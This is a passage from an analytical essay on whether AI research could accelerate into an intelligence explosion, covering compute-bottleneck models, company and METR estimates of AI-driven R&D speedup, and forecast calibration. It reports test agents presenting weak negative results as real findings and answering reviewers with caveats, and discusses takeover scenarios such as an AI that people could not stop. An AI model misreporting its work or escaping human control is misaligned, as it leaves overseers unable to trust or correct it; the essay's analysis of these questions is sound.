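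Whitfill and Wu also report that their results were qualitatively similar in every check they ran. That holds for the frontier-experiments version, where σ never exceeded 0.13, but the raw-compute version was less stable. Its σ fell from 2.58 to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. The last figure is just below 1, which would make the two inputs complements, but its margin of error extends above 1. With equal weights on the inputs, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise about 325-fold.

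*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven co-authors, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence on computing power mixed. They calculate that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months, but the calculation leaves out computing power. If σ were zero, progress would never become even twice as fast on the same chips.

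Better software can ease this problem by reducing the computing power that experiments need. If a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, the experiments keep pace with the researchers. This works as long as the experiments use models of a fixed ability. If developers use each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, and every test has to be on a model of about that level, the same chips can still run only the same number of tests. Developers might therefore do best to spend some time reducing the computing power AI needs without making it more capable, and then put the larger AI workforce to work on a superhuman system.

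### Do small experiments predict large ones?

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how big an experiment has to be. If a test on a model a thousandth the size of the best one is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, regards the required size as a crux in the debate about software intelligence explosions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI might get better at this.

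Some past improvements would have been hard to recognise at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they use little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of innovations like this, which became more valuable as models grew. If so, some of what looks like software progress came from buying more chips, and it would stop if developers stopped adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

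Tests of AI models as researchers in 2026 give some support to the idea that thinking can replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) describes an evaluation of how well AI chooses and interprets machine-learning experiments. It measures success with a compute multiplier, which expresses the improvements an AI makes as an equivalent increase in computing power. The multiplier rose when Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 spent more effort on reasoning. In one version, once the model had started an experiment, the testers didn't let it sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model commonly used the time to make numerical predictions of the results and to list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. One would expect these habits in a researcher who needs fewer experiments. But reasoning uses chips too, so a company with a fixed supply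 would have to take them from something else.

Another test found that better hardware didn't help. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the AI agent Codex repeated eight research projects on newer, faster chips. Its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. This shows that a weak researcher can't make good use of better equipment. Human-level AI may not have the same problem, since a better researcher is more likely to run out of equipment before it runs out of ideas.

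A model can also produce an explosion only because it leaves out this constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) holds the amount of hardware fixed and separates improvements that reduce the computing power needed to run AI from those that let it take over more research tasks. The distinction is useful because running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. But the paper models only the replacement of human researchers by AI, and explicitly leaves out the conditions under which a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent an explosion.

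A shortage of computing power matters most for the shorter windows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by only about 10% in a month, so a transition within days or weeks would have to rely on the hardware available at the start. Over five years, the stock would grow almost 400-fold. Even someone who believes that σ is close to zero could therefore expect substantial progress in five years, unless a lack of money or electricity slowed the growth in chips or the computing power needed for experiments grew just as fast.

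Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways for AI companies to estimate σ better. The best is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Running the same experiment with AI workers instead of human ones would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both.

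## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By November 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI was doing, and METR had spent eleven weeks investigating whether research at Anthropic was going faster. These figures are evidence about how fast progress will already be when human-level AI arrives, and whether each gain in ability makes the next one come sooner. Both affect how long the transition from human-level to superhuman AI takes. The figures don't measure that transition, which can't start until AI is as good as skilled people at research in general.

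### A large share of the work, a small gain in speed

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 80% of the company's code, according to a company figure that The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It would be a mistake to conclude that Anthropic's research goes five times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the team spends 30 writing code, 20 reviewing it, 30 waiting for experiments and 20 deciding what to try next. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, the team saves 24 days, and the project goes

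100 / 76 ≈ 1.3 times

as fast. Automating the rest of the coding would raise this only to 1.4. And if the AI writes so much code that reviewing it takes 30 days instead of 20, the speedup falls to less than 1.2. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

Measuring the share of work done by AI can also miss some of the ways it helps. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 because coding agents were good at finding such faults, and that one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who gets an answer within minutes instead of waiting for the next session works faster, even if AI does none of her project.

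### What the companies report about themselves

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising only the general direction. The figure had been 1% in March, as InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the other 74% went no faster, research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), even if the 26% took no time. Some of the 26% may also be work that nobody would have done if it had taken a person's time.

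OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

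OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. It had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and how long each task would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, and 55% of the successes needed help, they would have finished only 27% of all the tasks without help. High-level planning also made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these figures do.

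In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup from AI was large but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

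Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording suggested a clearer result than Anthropic had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

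### Handing over a whole project

The companies' figures mostly concern tasks that a researcher has already defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could carry out an entire project. They took two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but weren't yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for experiments, and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

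Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also left more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

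Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the choice of model or software caused the failures. Still, two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach. Two of the authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so the results fit a view they already held.

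Other tests make AI look better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI could reproduce the results of about 20% of published papers when given their code and data, and that fifteen months later it had reached the top of that benchmark. Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, its model Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But a model that chooses well at single decision points may still be unable to rescue a failing six-day project. Kirgis and colleagues tested the ability to rescue such a project, which AI would need before it could do research without people.

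Their result is compatible with the claims of a speedup. A laboratory can go faster by having agents do the engineering while people choose the research questions, and the companies say their researchers were working this way in 2026.

### METR's estimate of the speedup

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined data on training, computing power and staff, looked at results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

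The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate varies a good deal with the data and method used, but every variant shows a speedup.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the documentation for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
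| Anthropic, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The first two rows come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The lower figures from METR's other analyses come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models.

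METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.9 / 1.2, or 1.6.

Anthropic's employees thought the effect was far larger. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives the polls little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by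 the same amount. In the simple model of the 100-day project, if AI did 41% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole project would go only 1.6 times as fast.

The largest problem with METR's estimate is that outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That's a reasonable concern, but the index is Anthropic's own, and the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

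METR adds that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Taken at face value, the estimate makes the growth models' short transitions somewhat easier to believe. Eth and Davidson thought that soon after AI could do all AI research, AI software might improve three to six times as fast as before. Anthropic may have gone about a third to two thirds of the way to that multiple while people were still choosing the research questions. But benchmark points aren't the same as software efficiency, and a faster start doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating.

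### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress could accelerate by itself, without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Their test multiplies three quantities, and the result has to be above 1:

r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software)

The first is the returns to research, r. Software efficiency had been roughly tripling every year, and so had research effort, judging by staff numbers and the stock of AI chips. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, so the pace holds steady only if each doubling of efficiency brings a doubling of research effort.

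For the third quantity, they use the past relationship between models' ECI scores and training compute. It implies that when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), a model gains 6.5 points. A doubling adds about 4.5. Progress is therefore self-sustaining only if each extra point raises research effort by more than

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point was worth

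ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

This is a little over half of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower. They also think it is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the first input. Another estimate they list covers improvements in the whole process of building a model and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. With that figure, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the same 9% exceeds. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency isn't, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher. The calculation is therefore more useful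 for identifying which quantities the companies need to measure than for determining whether they have passed the threshold.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't show that AI progress can keep up its speed without more people and chips either. Suppose the strength of the feedback is 0.56, as 8.7% divided by 15.4% implies. An improvement in software then leads to further improvements 0.56 times as large, which lead to others 0.31 times as large, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. A company that keeps adding people and chips could therefore progress about twice as fast because of AI, and still slow down if it stopped adding them.

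### Naam's reading

Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. If we put Naam's range into their formula, the 16 points would have multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6 rather than 4. Accepting his range therefore means believing that employees greatly overstate how much AI helps the company, which isn't an extreme claim. METR's estimates imply a speedup from AI of about 1.6, close to the top of the range, though over a different period.

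noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other reasons. OpenAI's data show that agents can automate only short stretches of research. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in ability should buy a smaller speedup than the last, and further acceleration will need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up.

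His last point fairly described the public evidence when he wrote in September, but METR's findings count against it. His other points don't depend on it, because they are about whether a speedup will cause further speedups. A period of faster progress followed by a new steady pace would fit them well. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom noahpinion also cites, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last.

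The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years through persistence and many easy gains. The comparison is weakest when it comes to judging results. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to recognise that their research wasn't good enough.

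### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research drew attention mainly because of who wrote it. According to Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים*, its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most closely associated with modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work at AI companies signed it in a personal capacity.

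The paper warns that years of progress could take place in months or less, but it treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain, so citing it as a prediction of one overstates its claim. According to InfoCom, its authors accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of fully automating research and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They want governments to prepare because there may be little time to act once one begins.

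They also want companies to be required to report how much of their research is automated and how fast they are progressing. That would provide some of the data that Cunningham and colleagues lack.

### What each view predicts next

If the feedback is close to sustaining itself, METR's multiple should keep rising, perhaps from 2 to 4 within a year, and each ECI point should soon be worth more than 15% in research effort. On Naam's view, the multiple should level off while costs keep climbing. One more measurement might not show which is right. If the multiple rose steadily from 2 to 4 during 2027, Anthropic would make three years of progress at the old rate, compared with two if the multiple stayed at 2. METR's present range, 1.3 to 3, includes both averages, 2 and 3.

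METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the following twelve months, but it changed its view several times during the investigation and isn't confident in the conclusion. Some forecasters reacted strongly anyway. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, for years the best-known defender of gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. thezvi, who had expected something like METR's result, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting.

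Sceptics who stress experiments and judgement should expect scores on easily checked tasks to keep rising faster than the quality of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If the papers' original authors began to accept the agents' work, that would be stronger evidence against the sceptics' view than another rise in benchmark scores.

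The view that AI could go from human-level to superhuman in hours or days is harder to test this way. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become superhuman, so he should expect their help with research to stop growing at some point. That help would be little evidence of how fast a different kind of AI could improve. Yudkowsky expected ordinary progress until a critical point, so smooth progress wouldn't count against his view unless it continued well past human level.

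The multiple could also fall next year because AI companies voluntarily slowed down, even if the feedback had become stronger. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for such a slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did the same in September.

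## When a confident estimate is overconfident

Two of several LessWrong readers who discussed Littman's 1% thought it was far too low. One said a human-level AI would have a blueprint of its own design, more computing power and memory than a person, a closer connection to code, and the ability to modify itself, which sounded like "a pretty straightforward recipe for creating superhuman intelligence". The other wasn't sure what probability to give, but called 1% "unreasonably low" and said anything under about 40% seemed low too.

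The reader who suggested 40% had just given one of the better arguments for Littman's view. Learning programs have many settings whose best values nobody can work out in advance. If changing one from 0.48 to 0.53 gives a different answer, the program still needs an outside check to tell which answer is right, and an AI that chose badly could damage its own reasoning. Someone else replied that the AI could test altered copies of itself on puzzles in simulated worlds and keep the ones that learned faster.

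Littman's estimate of 1% is more confident than Nilsson's 90%, because it means there is only a 1% chance he is wrong, compared with 10% for Nilsson. Anyone who dismisses Nilsson's estimate because nobody could be that sure about such a thing has even more reason to dismiss Littman's.

A forecast isn't overconfident just because someone disagrees with it. A doctor who has seen a patient's scan may put the chance of cancer at 1% when a colleague who hasn't seen it would say 40%. She is overconfident only if the scan doesn't justify 1%, or if clearly more than one in a hundred of the patients she gives a 1% chance turn out to have cancer.

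### Scoring the two forecasts

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome:

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better in both cases.

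| Five-year transition | Littman (1%) | Nilsson (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty if it happens | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Brier penalty if it doesn't | 0.0001 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it happens | 4.61 | 0.11 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't | 0.01 | 2.30 |

Nobody can fill in the outcome yet, but anyone with a probability of her own can work out who she should expect to score better. Suppose she gives a five-year transition the probability c. Under the logarithmic rule, she should expect Nilsson to have the lower penalty if

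0.105c + 2.303(1 − c) < 4.605c + 0.010(1 − c),

which holds whenever c is above about 34%. The dividing line is below 50% because being wrong would cost Littman twice as much as it would cost Nilsson.

Under the Brier rule, the dividing line is halfway between the two forecasts, at 45.5%. A reader who puts the probability at 40% should therefore expect Nilsson to do better under the logarithmic rule (a penalty of 1.42 against 1.85) and Littman to do better under the Brier rule (0.39 against 0.49). The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Pat Hayes and Monica Anderson, who both gave zero for every window, would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty if a five-year transition happened.

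Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Someone who believes 40% should expect a logarithmic penalty of 0.67 if she says so, far lower than the penalty she expects for Littman's or Nilsson's estimate. If the evidence supports 40%, Littman and Nilsson are both overconfident, in opposite directions.

A forecast can also score well and still be overconfident. The 2023 survey medians suggested a roughly 17% chance of going from human-level to superhuman AI within five years. Someone who accepts that figure should expect Littman's forecast to score much better than Nilsson's, even though she thinks Littman's 1% is much too low.

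Even when we know the outcome, we won't know whether either man was well calibrated. Suppose we want to know whether events that Littman gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time or 20% of the time. If the transition takes longer than five years, we will learn almost nothing, because that result is only about 1.2 times (0.99 / 0.80) as likely if the rate is 1% as if it is 20%. A transition within five years would be much stronger evidence, and would suggest overconfidence, because it is 20 times as likely if the rate is 20%. But it would still be only one case, and someone who is perfectly calibrated will occasionally see an event they gave a 1% chance happen.

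Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. Even after a hundred separate forecasts of 1%, a well-calibrated person has a 37% chance of seeing none of the events occur. *Overconfident Pessimism* points out that weather forecasters are much more accurate than most experts because they find out every week whether they were right. Practice at forecasting anything seems to make people less overconfident in general, so a good record on other questions is some reassurance. But forecasters have had no earlier human-level AIs to practise on.

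### When the argument itself may be wrong

Without a record, we can ask how sure a forecaster would have to be of her own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X that the event happens, then

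P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Flaws of this size aren't rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

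The effect is just as strong for a rapid transition. Take an argument which implies that the chance of a five-year transition is 0.01%. If the argument is 95% likely to be sound, and the chance would otherwise be 20%, the overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 1%.

So an estimate of 1% may already allow for the possibility of error. Littman didn't explain how he chose his number, but we can work out how sure he would have to be of his argument about experiments to reach it. Suppose the argument, if sound, rules out a five-year transition. Then how sure he has to be depends on how likely he would think the transition was without the argument. We can do the same for Nilsson by imagining an argument that, if sound, makes the transition certain.

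| Chance of a five-year transition if the argument fails | How sure Littman must be to reach 1% | How sure Nilsson must be to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 89% |
| 17% | 94% | 88% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 83% |

The reader who thought 40% was about the lowest reasonable figure would have to be nearly certain that an AI must learn through slow experiments to accept Littman's 1%. Such certainty is hard to justify for a broad claim about intelligence. But a reader who would say only 5% without his argument can reach 1% by finding it fairly convincing. Nilsson needs to be more than 80% sure in every row of the table, though he called his answers "maybe hasty".

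A second argument can justify more confidence if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, there is a 4% chance that both are flawed. Littman's later argument about NP-complete problems is too weak to justify much more confidence.

Ord and colleagues say an error can occur in the background theory, the model built on it, or the calculations. In growth models of AI research, these are roughly the economics of diminishing returns, the equation, and the code. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only 73% sure of the whole. This doesn't tell her whether to raise or lower a moderate forecast such as 40%, because the right figure could be higher or lower. But an estimate very close to zero can be far off only by being too low, and one very close to 100% only by being too high.

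A forecast of exactly zero has the same problem. Ord and colleagues point out that a proof that an event is impossible rules it out only if the proof is correct. Hayes may have had an excellent reason to think a rapid transition was impossible, but to give zero he must also have been certain that the reason was correct.

### Carrier's figure for extinction

The most extreme estimate in Kruel's interviews was Carrier's, and it was about extinction rather than the speed of the transition. Kruel asked how likely it was that "badly done" AI would wipe out humanity, and Carrier split such AI into two kinds. The first has more power than its builders realised and may kill people, but humans "will prevail, and very quickly". The second has enough power to stop people from taking that power away. Carrier put the chance that the first kind would ever cause involuntary extinction at less than 10⁻²⁰.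 That is smaller than the chance of picking one particular second at random from a period 200 times the age of the universe.

Readers called it wildly overconfident to give such a tiny probability that the first kind of AI would kill everyone, though one suspected "fancy footwork based on definitions". If the first kind of AI is defined as the kind that people defeat, the probability is tiny by definition. The definitions do explain this figure, so it is harmless but uninformative.

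Carrier put the chance of anyone ever building an AI that people couldn't stop at less than 10⁻²⁰, which is a claim about the world. If such an AI did exist, he thought the chance of extinction was between 33% and 67%. His overall estimate of the chance of extinction was therefore tiny only because he was almost perfectly certain that nobody would ever build one.

Carrier's reasons were that AI depends on power stations, on servers that people can smash and on a network that they can switch off, and that any attempt to replace these would be too obvious to succeed. Someone might find these reasons enough for 99% confidence, but his figure requires far more. If there is even a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of such an AI if it is, the probability is about 10⁻⁹, a hundred billion times his figure. Carrier also expected that AI starting fifty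 years after the interview would probably become superhuman within days, so it's hard to see how he could be so sure what such a machine couldn't do.

### Multiplying stages

Demski estimated the risk of extinction by breaking it into five conditions and multiplying their probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous | 0.1 |
| Nobody has socialised it | 0.1 |
| It finds spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
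| It has a goal that is very bad for humans | 0.5 |
| It has no equally capable peers | 0.1 |

The product is 0.00045, or 0.045%. He rounded this up to 0.1% because disaster could also happen in other ways. A commenter noticed that his first version included an extra factor of 0.1 by mistake, which made his estimate ten times too low.

He also worried about the method more generally. He had listed factors that might reduce the risk and multiplied them together, so each one lowered his estimate. He wondered whether he had found so many only because he had been looking for them.

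Yudkowsky later called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to 0.5⁶, or about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would have given him 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, for the last two, according to Arbital's version of *Multiple stage fallacy*, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

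In the post that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the error Yudkowsky puts "first and foremost" is failing to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that all the earlier stages have happened. If Trump has won the early contests, then Silver was wrong about his appeal, so Trump's chances at the later stages are better. A commenter on LessWrong gave a simpler example. A jar contains 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones is one third, not one third multiplied by itself 100 times, because once the first bean is blue, the rest are certain to be.

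Demski's conditions may be linked in a similar way. Builders who let an AI run by itself may also neglect to socialise it, and an unsocialised AI is more likely to have bad goals. If we keep his first and third numbers but raise the others to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 to account for these links, none of which looks extreme, the product is about 0.57%, over 12 times his answer.

People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, which distorts an estimate more when the event has more stages. Someone who won't go above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than 11%, however likely it is. Reading about overconfidence can make this worse, because a forecaster who has learned to distrust answers like 95% may be too cautious at every stage and end up overconfident that the event won't happen.

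A sceptic could get close to Littman's 1% by arguing that a five-year transition needs six things: AI can do AI research without people, software progress speeds up instead of slowing down, there are enough chips for experiments, training runs are short, skill at research carries over to other work, and nobody slows the project down. If she gives each a 50% chance and multiplies them together, she gets 1.6%.

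But the first item is largely true by assumption, since the estimate already takes human-level AI as given. If she removes it, keeps 50% for the second, and gives the others 70%, 80%, 80% and 80% if the earlier ones hold, she gets 18%. The second item isn't strictly necessary, since in the growth model progress could slow down and still fit within five years. Another part of the fallacy is that a list of stages often describes only one route to the outcome.

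Yudkowsky's recommendation to give up multiplying the probabilities of stages altogether seems too strong. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the errors come from the probabilities people put into it. Listing the stages can also expose an assumption that a single estimate would hide.

The opposite mistake makes an event look too likely. The forum writer TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes adding up the probabilities of many separate ways something could happen, each slightly overestimated. People rarely write out the sum. More often, they just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, and leave the listener to assume that the total is high.

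Treating possibilities as independent when they tend to succeed or fail together makes an estimate too high if any one of them would be enough. Someone could make this mistake with Muehlhauser and Salamon's seven advantages of digital minds. If each had an independent 20% chance of producing a transition within five years, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that slow experiments would block all seven, and otherwise each has an independent 40% chance of working. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 49%. The same mistake makes an estimate too low when every stage has to happen.

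### Which way forecasters have erred

AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known give some evidence about which way people tend to be wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

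| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models lay behind all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than four. They are still a reason to be careful with the superforecasters' estimate, from a separate study, of an 8% chance that AI progress accelerates threefold.

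The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Neither rule helps much in estimating the chance of a rapid step from human-level to superhuman AI, because no such step has ever happened.

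The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters on its later panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but if they keep revising them upward, their earlier forecasts were probably too low.

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for a set of research-engineering problems and for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, were almost exactly right. They expected 88% on a software-engineering test where the best model reached 81%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test where it reached 82%. Their largest mistake was expecting OpenAI,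 Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

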